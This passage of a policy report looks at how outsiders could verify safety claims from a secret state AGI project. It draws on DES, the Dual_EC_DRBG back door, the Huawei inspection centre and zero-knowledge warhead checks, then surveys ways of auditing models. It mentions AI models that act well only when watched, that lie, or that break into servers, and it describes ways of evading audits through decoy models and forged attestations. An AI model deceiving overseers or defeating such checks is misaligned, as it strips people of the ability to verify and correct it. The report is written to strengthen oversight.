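After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its rules secret because they would have revealed the attack. It worked against many other ciphers, and the United States did not want to lose its advantage over other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but readers could check the published tables against his rules.

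The secrecy may also have left DES weaker than it could have been. By 1994 Mitsuru Matsui had found a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, that needed less data. Coppersmith recalled that a stronger version of one design rule would have given more protection against it, but he did not think the stronger version had been among the criteria. Outside cryptographers might have noticed the omission if they had seen the criteria in 1977, though there is no way to know.

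Publishing the cipher did a lot of good even without the reasons, because it gave academics a serious design to study. In a later article, Landau credits it with helping to create a community of public cryptographers. Members of that community eventually rediscovered the secret attack.

### The random number generator with a suspected back door

When NIST needed a successor to DES in 1997, it held an open contest. Cryptographers from around the world attacked the entries in public, and a Belgian design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The planners worried about what to do if the NSA told NIST of a classified weakness in one entry, since NIST could not have explained the rejection, but they never had to decide.

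The NSA avoided this kind of scrutiny with its next project, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. According to Kostyuk and Landau, the agency first took the generator to two standards bodies with few or no academic members. By the time NIST considered it, much of the work was finished.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backward to find the number is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number, s. It uses s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce its next secret number. Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P = d × Q. That person could then take the output and calculate:

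d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This reveals the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. The published output omits a few bits, but an attacker can guess them. About 32 bytes of output are enough for the attack, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

NIST approved the generator in 2006 as one of four options, although it was far slower than the others and researchers had already found a slight bias in its output. Project Bullrun notes that the standard described it as the only option whose security was related to a hard problem in number theory. That was accurate, but the hard problem gave no protection against anyone who knew d. When NIST looked into a possible back door, it found no evidence that anyone had corrupted the generator, but it should have asked whether anyone could have.

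In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed a cryptography conference how such a back door would work. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought their warning to a wider audience. The standard stayed in force for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers used Edward Snowden's documents to report that the NSA had been inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. NIST soon advised people to stop using the generator, and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. The public has never seen d, so the evidence against the NSA is those documents, the generator's odd design and the agency's efforts to get it approved.

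Users could have made the back door useless by generating their own points so that nobody knew d, and the NSA used that option to dismiss NIST's concerns. But Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe how the standard avoided changes that would have destroyed the back door. The NSA had said that both designs were sound, but the unexplained choice of tables in DES made users safer, while the unexplained choice of points in Dual_EC_DRBG probably made them less safe.

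### HAWK, a flaw that anyone could check

The case of HAWK in 2026 went very differently. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's latest open contest, which sought digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK had advanced to the third round in May after 18 months of evaluation. NIST had said openly that HAWK relied on relatively new assumptions that needed more study, according to a forum thread, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

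An Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography then had Claude Mythos Preview work on it. In about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, the model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but did not know whether an attacker could find one. For a small version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

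Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28, with code to demonstrate it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the next day. Others could check the mathematics and run the code without trusting Anthropic or having access to the model.

Checking is not always so easy. In the same project, the model sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of at least 200. Finding the idea took about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct, because nobody can carry out the attack in practice. Human experts had also missed HAWK's flaw for two years despite open review, and a spy agency that found it first could have kept quiet.

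### Which safety findings give away capability

A classified AGI project would be in a harder position than the designers of DES, who kept their reasons secret but published the cipher, so anyone could attack it. The AGI project would give advice based on a model that nobody outside the project could run. It would also have to consider how much each finding would help a rival build a better model.

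| Finding | Example | Help to a rival | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure report | The model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched | Little, beyond a warning | Look for the same fault in public models |
| Evaluation method | A test that catches this behavior | Some, if the test shows how to get more out of a model | Run the test on public models |
| Interpretability result | A signal inside the network that appears when the model lies | Varies widely | Look for a similar signal in open-weight models |
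| Training method | A way of training that removes the behavior | Potentially a lot | Try it on smaller models |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined a closely related problem in their 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked whether joint research would improve AI everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in shared software. They concluded that rivals could most easily cooperate on ways of verifying claims about AI systems and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked more difficult.

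They were writing about cooperation, so their conclusions only partly apply to publication. Reading a report gives a rival no access to anyone's computers, which removes most of the opportunity for sabotage. But published findings also reach everyone else, including criminals and governments that would never have joined the research.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a good precedent for sharing a safety measure with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and a failure report about an AI model can often be just as simple.

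Evaluation methods are less straightforward, because testers have to find out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and was later built into some products. In Anthropic's more recent work on AES, Claude at first insisted that it could not improve on known attacks, and found an improvement only after a researcher repeatedly told it to aim higher. If a test report included such instructions, a rival would learn how to get more from its own models. A project could publish what a test measures and how the model scored, but withhold the instructions.

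The risk of publishing *interpretability* research, which studies what happens inside a network, depends on the result. A method for detecting lies would mostly help overseers, but with a map of the parts that make a model refuse dangerous requests, anyone with stolen weights would know what to remove.

The most recent proposals disagree sharply about how secret training methods should be. The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan would publish nearly all of them as part of a deal with China, while RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets would split knowledge of them even among a developer's own staff. Without such a deal, a state project would almost certainly take RAND's approach.

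### When safety research makes models more capable

RAND's approach would be reasonable for many safety methods, because they often make a model more useful as well. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, helps make models less harmful and also makes them better at following instructions. If the project published every method labeled "safety", it would give away a good part of its lead.

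But the project could use the same argument to withhold almost anything, because a method that made a model more honest would also make it more useful. Officials would need to estimate how much a finding would save a rival and compare that with the danger of leaving other developers without it. If a method removed a tendency to deceive and cut training costs by 2 percent, the case for publishing it would be strong. If it halved those costs, the project might publish only the failure and a general description of the remedy.

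Publishing safety results while keeping the reasons secret would bring back the problem of unexplained advice. Suppose the project announced, without evidence, that developers should stop training models in a certain way because it made the models deceptive. Following the advice might set a foreign laboratory back by months. The laboratory could reasonably suspect that the Americans wanted to slow it down, or that the recommended alternative would make its models easier to hack.

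The project could try to show good faith by following its own advice. This helped with AES, which the NSA later approved for protecting classified data. But it does not always prove much. The NSA told NIST that its own devices ran Dual_EC_DRBG, but a back door that only the NSA could open would not have endangered the NSA.

### Publishing only the good results

A project can also mislead people with true results. Suppose its staff test 20 safety methods that do nothing, and each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one method appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the project published one positive result and classified the other 19 results, other developers might adopt a useless method and feel safer.

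Deliberate selection would be worse. Officials could publish accurate results for the tests a model passed and classify the results for those it failed.

The best remedy is for the project to record each major safety test, before running it, in a register that an outside inspector holds. When the project publishes a result, the inspector would state how many related tests it had run, how many had produced the opposite result and how many remained secret. A statement such as "one of 20 methods worked" would greatly help readers judge the result while revealing almost nothing about the methods to a rival. The inspector would also have to look for unregistered tests, which could show up in the project's computing logs.

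### Replicating a result without the model

Even an honest project can be wrong. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations persuaded them it would not. Kokotajlo, in his AI Futures Project essay, expects an AGI project to have similar arguments with fewer calculations and more speculation. The physicists could rely on known laws of physics, and others could later repeat their work. Scientists have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained model will end up with, so others would have to repeat the experiments.

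Outsiders could repeat some of the project's experiments on public models. If a training method makes a secret model deceptive, it may do the same to a smaller one, and the project could publish code that shows this, as Anthropic did for HAWK. The project should test the demonstration on a public model first, because some faults may appear only in more capable systems, and outsiders who found nothing might wrongly conclude that the warning was false.

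For faults of that kind, the project could let outside scientists design an experiment, have an inspector run it on the secret model, and receive an agreed set of numbers without seeing the weights. A second team inside the project, with a different manager, could repeat important results, though it would be less independent than outsiders. If open-weight models later caught up, anyone could test the original claim. The project should therefore publish precise predictions, such as how often a model will deceive its overseers under stated conditions, so that later researchers can check them.

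### Who decides what to release

The history of American cipher standards shows why it matters who makes the final decision. In 1989 NIST and the NSA set up a joint working group with three members from each agency. Disputes could go to the secretaries of commerce and defense, and Kostyuk and Landau think the Defense Department's view was very likely to prevail. NIST's members favored a signature method already popular in industry, but NIST's director deferred to the NSA. The public mostly did not know that NIST had argued for stronger protection, so cryptographers blamed both agencies.

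A panel for an AGI project would face the same problem if appeals went to the official in charge of the project. Most of its members should come from outside the project and the intelligence agencies. They would need clearances and enough technical knowledge to estimate what a rival would gain, and the project should not be able to remove them. The project would argue its case and the panel would decide. A president could still overrule the panel on national security grounds, but would have to tell Congress in writing. The panel should publish its votes, including dissents, even when it cannot publish the finding.

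The default for publication should depend on the kind of finding. Failure reports could go out within 30 days unless the project showed that publishing them would cause a specific harm. The panel could release evaluation methods and interpretability results within 90 days, without the sensitive details. Training methods could stay secret unless the panel found that other developers were running a serious risk without them. If a fault affected models already in use, the project would first warn their developers privately, and the panel would set a date for telling the public.

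For each piece of unexplained advice, the panel should also record what would make the secrecy unnecessary. The main reason for hiding IBM's design rules was gone by about 1991, after Biham, Shamir and others had published the attack, but Coppersmith's explanation did not come out until 1994. A panel could require the explanation to be released within 60 days of such a publication.

The hardest decisions would involve findings that the government wanted to exploit. Anthropic asks what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people already use, and says the answer needs input from academia, government and industry. A state project would have a conflict of interest that Anthropic did not have with HAWK, because intelligence agencies might want to keep the break secret so they could read other countries' messages. They might also want to keep secret a flaw that let them take control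 of a rival's AI. If American hospitals and banks used systems with the same flaw, secrecy would leave them exposed too. Officials who hoped to use the flaw should not have a vote on whether to disclose it.

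## Nuclear warhead inspection and the Huawei centre: checking a secret without revealing it

Outsiders would have more reason to believe a secret project's safety findings if someone had checked them against the model itself, which can be done without publishing the model. In Britain, inspectors with security clearances examined the confidential code of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, and an oversight board published conclusions every year. Physicists have designed a stricter method for nuclear warheads, which lets an inspector determine whether a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. Both methods could be adapted to AI, though adapting the second is much harder.

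### Inspectors on Huawei's payroll

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, signed a contract for Huawei equipment in 2005. The Chinese state might be able to use flaws in the equipment to intercept calls or disrupt the network, but officials did not raise this risk with ministers until 2006. In 2010 the government persuaded Huawei to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff would look for such flaws.

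Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. The staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers, so GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could veto any appointment through vetting. The centre's director was a former deputy director of GCHQ. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was still unhappy. Its members said in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that they had assumed GCHQ ran the centre until they asked. They called it "a self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. They also found that Huawei had not begun to release all the code the centre needed until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened.

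The government kept the staff at Huawei anyway. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) argued that this was the best way to guarantee full access to products, code and engineers. Huawei had signed confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, so showing the suppliers' code to outsiders would have been complicated.

To compensate, the government gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. GCHQ made the final decision when members disagreed. Each year auditors from Ernst & Young, who also held clearances, checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. Their main complaint about 2018 was that Huawei sometimes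 missed its deadlines for handing over equipment and code.

The inspectors criticized Huawei harshly even though it employed them, so the safeguards seem to have worked. A state AGI project could also put inspectors on its payroll to give them access, and let an outside body control their hiring and pay. But GCHQ did not work for Huawei, whereas an American government that owned the model would also decide which inspectors got clearances. Liu's proposed assessors for private models would have the same problem.

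### What the inspectors found

In 2017 the HCSEC Oversight Board said that the centre had provided assurance that the risks were under control (*Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, 2017). The 2018 report was the first in which the board could not say this (Telecoms Tech News, 2019). In its *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and offered only "limited assurance" about the long-term risks.

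The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. They found that the software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later release, but that release still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, which made the code look safer than it was. The NCSC did not believe the Chinese state was responsible for the defects.

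The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), considered the board's report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government up to then. The board had decided that it did not need a confidential annex, so the public received its full analysis. The report described the types of flaw and gave examples, but did not explain how to break into a particular network.

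Even after eight years, the inspectors also could not be sure that the source code they were reading matched the software in British networks. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that the equipment runs. To confirm the match, the inspectors needed to compile the source code themselves and get machine code equivalent to what the equipment was running. Huawei's build process was so disorganized that they could not do this at any useful scale.

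### What publication changed

Publication seems to have put some pressure on Huawei. In 2016 the centre had described many of the same problems in a report that Huawei rejected. After the board made its concerns public, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, although American pressure on the company was also growing. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded steady progress on specific faults but "no overall improvement" in software quality during 2020.

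The reports had less influence on whether Britain bought the equipment, and the board had no power over purchases. In January 2020, after two reports had offered only limited assurance, the government still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of the network, as Tech Monitor reported. The government reversed that decision in July and banned new Huawei 5G equipment.

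The main reason was new American sanctions, which the NCSC expected to force Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips. The sanctions also threatened to stop Huawei from sending equipment to the centre, because the centre was legally part of Huawei. The inspectors' findings had some influence, since the agency cited Huawei's poor engineering record as a reason to doubt it could manage the redesign safely. The Council on Foreign Relations also pointed to politics, including the COVID-19 crisis and the crackdown in Hong Kong. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) states that the board had no input into the decisions.

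The centre moved to a separate company, which Huawei still indirectly owned, and the published reports then stopped. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. The inspectors were apparently still working, but a minister could keep their conclusions from the public.

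### A warhead test that gives the same reading for every design

The Huawei inspectors saw all the secrets, so everyone had to trust them not to leak any. Inspectors from a rival country could never have such access to a nuclear weapon. Arms control talks have not dealt with verifying individual warheads, partly because an inspection might expose classified information, according to the physicist Alexander Glaser in Princeton Alumni Weekly. The lack of warhead verification is one reason nobody abroad can confirm a published stockpile count.

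The usual proposal is an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston argue that such barriers make the equipment more complex and harder to certify. The country that owns the warhead may fear that the device is recording its design, while the inspector may fear that someone has rigged the light to always turn green.

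They borrowed their alternative from cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof, which computer scientists invented in the 1980s, convinces someone that a claim is true and tells them nothing else. For a warhead, the claim is that it matches another warhead that both sides accept as genuine, known as the reference item. The inspection works like this:

1. The owner prepares two sets of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into lasting bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the owner can put some bubbles in beforehand.
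2. In secret, the owner preloads each detector with the complement of the count it expects from the reference item. The preload and the expected count add up to the same total everywhere.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference item and which goes behind the item under test.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both items, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

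Suppose there are just three detectors and the agreed total is 5,000, the figure in a simulation that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos. The other numbers here are invented. In the fake, someone has removed some heavy metal, so more neutrons reach detector B.

| Detector | Secret preload | Neutrons through genuine item | Total | Neutrons through fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,800 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
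| B | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 | 3,900 | 5,500 |
| C | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 5,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine item of any design gives 5,000 at every detector, so the inspector learns nothing about this item's design. The fake gives 5,500 at detector B.

Real counts vary by chance. With an average of 5,000, the standard deviation is √5,000, or about 71, so an excess of 500 is about seven standard deviations and very unlikely to be luck. But if the preloads were exact, the totals would vary by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about √1,200, or 35, at detector A and √3,400, or 58, at detector B. An inspector who repeated the test many times could work out from this how many neutrons had passed through each part of the warhead. The owner therefore has to let the preloads vary at random as the counts do, so that every total has a standard deviation of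 about 71.

The inspector's random choice also guards against another kind of cheating. An owner with a fake could preload one set of detectors to match it and hope that the inspector puts that set behind the fake. This works half the time; otherwise, neither item gives a flat result. The chance that it works five times in a row is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent.

### From simulations to metal cubes

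Calculations in Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) suggested that the method could detect missing material while revealing nothing about a genuine item. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues then tried it with real neutrons and detectors. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), they confirmed that two arrangements of metal cubes were identical without revealing their shape or composition, though the arrangements were much simpler than a warhead. In 2018 a group at MIT tested a different method, which uses gamma rays, on mock-ups containing depleted uranium.

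None of these experiments showed how inspectors could confirm that the reference item is real. If the owner supplied a fake reference and a matching fake for the test, every detector would still read 5,000. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe their method as a form of "template matching", which can show only that an item matches the template. Inspectors could partly solve this by picking a deployed missile at short notice and taking the reference from it, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on. Both sides would then have to guard that warhead until the test. This makes fraud harder and riskier, but it does not prove that the reference is real.

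### Proving which model took the test

Like the Huawei centre, inspectors of an AI project would have to make sure that the software they examined was the software people actually use. This should be easier for model weights, because they are a fixed file that nobody has to compile.

The project could make a *cryptographic commitment* to the weights. A computer runs the weights file, together with a secret random number, through a function that produces a 64-character code. Nobody can work backward from the code to the weights or find a second file that gives the same code. If the project published the code in March, an inspector could recalculate it on site in June and confirm that the file had not changed.

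This takes little time even for very large models. The largest open-weight models have a trillion or more parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which a processor handling two gigabytes a second would get through in about 17 minutes. The project should also commit to the model's instructions, tools and safety filters, because changing these can change its behavior even if the weights stay the same.

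A commitment identifies the model but does not show how it did on a test. *Secure hardware* could show this. Some chips can create a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The project would send in its weights and the auditor its test questions, both encrypted, and neither would see what the other had sent. The chip would check the weights against the commitment, run the test and release only the agreed scores. It would also sign a statement, called an attestation, listing the software it had run.

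Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since its H100 generation. Zhu and colleagues benchmarked the H100 in 2024 and found that the feature slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. A trillion-parameter model needs several chips, which must also encrypt the data they exchange, but the overhead is still small relative to running the model.

The third option is a *mathematical proof* that the committed model produced a particular answer, so the checker does not have to trust the chip. The project turns every step of the model's calculation into equations, and the checker tests them at random points without ever seeing the weights. A false result would almost certainly fail this test, much as a random choice of detectors exposes a fake warhead.

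Such proofs take a great deal of computation. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang described zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours for each run. A test with 10,000 short questions would take one processor 22 years, or 1,000 processors eight days. This estimate could be too high, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each word and newer proof systems may be faster. But a test in which an AI agent worked for hours would take far more computation to prove than a short question.

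Auditors could often rerun just a random sample of the recorded answers. If the project had falsified 1 percent of 10,000 answers, an auditor who reran 300 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false answer (1 − 0.99^300). This takes very little computing, but the auditor has to run the committed weights on a computer they trust. They must also allow for tiny rounding differences, which can make the same model answer differently the second time.

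| Method | What it shows | Rough extra cost for a trillion-parameter model | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights have not changed | Minutes of computing | The standard cryptography |
| Secure hardware | This model got this score on this test | A few percent more running time | The chip, its maker and whoever can touch it |
| Mathematical proof | This model gave this answer | Hours per short answer | The mathematics and the proof software |
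| Rerunning a sample | Few of the recorded answers are false | A small part of the original test | The computer used for the rerun |

### How much access auditors need

All these methods work best when the auditor only wants to see the model's answers, but some audits require looking inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes one of the few experiments to measure the effect of such access. The experiment used small neural networks trained to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model they could see, how many questions they could ask and how large they were.

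The first task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. Asking more questions and using a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the model's internals. The second task was to detect a developer who reported the model's answer to a different question. Access to the internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. The third task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to a single hidden layer provided most of the improvement, but more access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training.

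Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources can partly substitute for one another, so an auditor who cannot see a model's internals might ask for more computing instead. That would be a poor substitute in a secret project, where the main worries are that the model lies or that managers falsify results, because access mattered most in the tasks that tested for these. The evidence is limited, since the models in the first two tasks were tiny and a frontier model's lies might be harder to detect than those of the four models tested.

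Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outside investigators had after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove anything non-public from their report.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to tell readers how much an audit like this can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly describe a single system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which requires giving auditors more internal information and letting them examine the organization as a whole. The third and fourth levels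 are not yet achievable.

They also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. This would be particularly useful for a secret project, because outsiders would not hear about new training that had invalidated an old finding. A commitment would make the rule easy to apply, since the finding would lapse as soon as the project used weights with a different code.

A government could describe deceiving its auditors as protecting a secret, so a state AGI project would need something close to the fourth level, which rules out serious deception.

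### What a perfect test result would leave out

If all the technology worked, an inspector could tell Congress which model took which test and what score it received. Congress would still need specialists to tell it whether the test was a good one, since a test might cover hacking but miss deception.

Congress also could not be sure that this was the project's only model, or its best, which is the same problem as with the reference warhead. The project could commit to a safe, mediocre model and let inspectors test it thoroughly, while using a different one for its real work. To find the other model, inspectors could check the computing logs for unexplained use. They could also make unannounced visits to teams that were using AI and check the code of the model on their machines, much as arms inspectors might choose a missile at short notice.

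A test score also doesn't show whether leaders use the model lawfully. Secure hardware could record who gave the model orders and block it from running without approval from several people. But someone would still have to read the orders and decide whether they were legal, because no proof about the weights can show that.

### Could both sides trust the hardware?

An auditor's computer might leak the weights. The project could largely prevent this by keeping the computer in one of the project's own buildings with no outside connection, letting the auditor take away only a few numbers, and destroying the computer's storage afterward.

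The auditor's worry that the project's hardware might produce false reports is harder to address, because the project would own the building and could open the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used less than $1,000 of equipment to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and could then forge attestations, including ones used to verify Nvidia's AI chips. The chipmakers generally say that their protections are not meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine.

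The chip's maker is another weak point, because an attestation is only as reliable as the keys the maker puts in the chip. A government might pressure the maker to hand over a key or sign a false statement. After Dual_EC_DRBG, an auditor would have good reason to consider this.

The auditor could reduce these risks by buying chips from ordinary stock and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. Both sides could seal and guard the room. They could also run the same test on machines from different makers, so that a cheat would have to corrupt each machine in the same way. Physicists avoided this problem in the warhead test by using detectors without electronics, which are much easier to inspect, but a frontier model can't run on hardware that simple.

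With these precautions, inspectors working for Congress could probably rely on secure hardware to catch ordinary misreporting, provided they were in the room and could rerun tests themselves. The hardware would be much less reliable if the project's leaders were determined to deceive them and had an intelligence agency's help. Today's hardware would not be good enough for inspections between the United States and China. An American company designs the leading AI chips and holds their cryptographic keys, so Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe an attestation from those chips, and Americans would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. The two governments would first need to develop a testing machine that both could take apart and rebuild.
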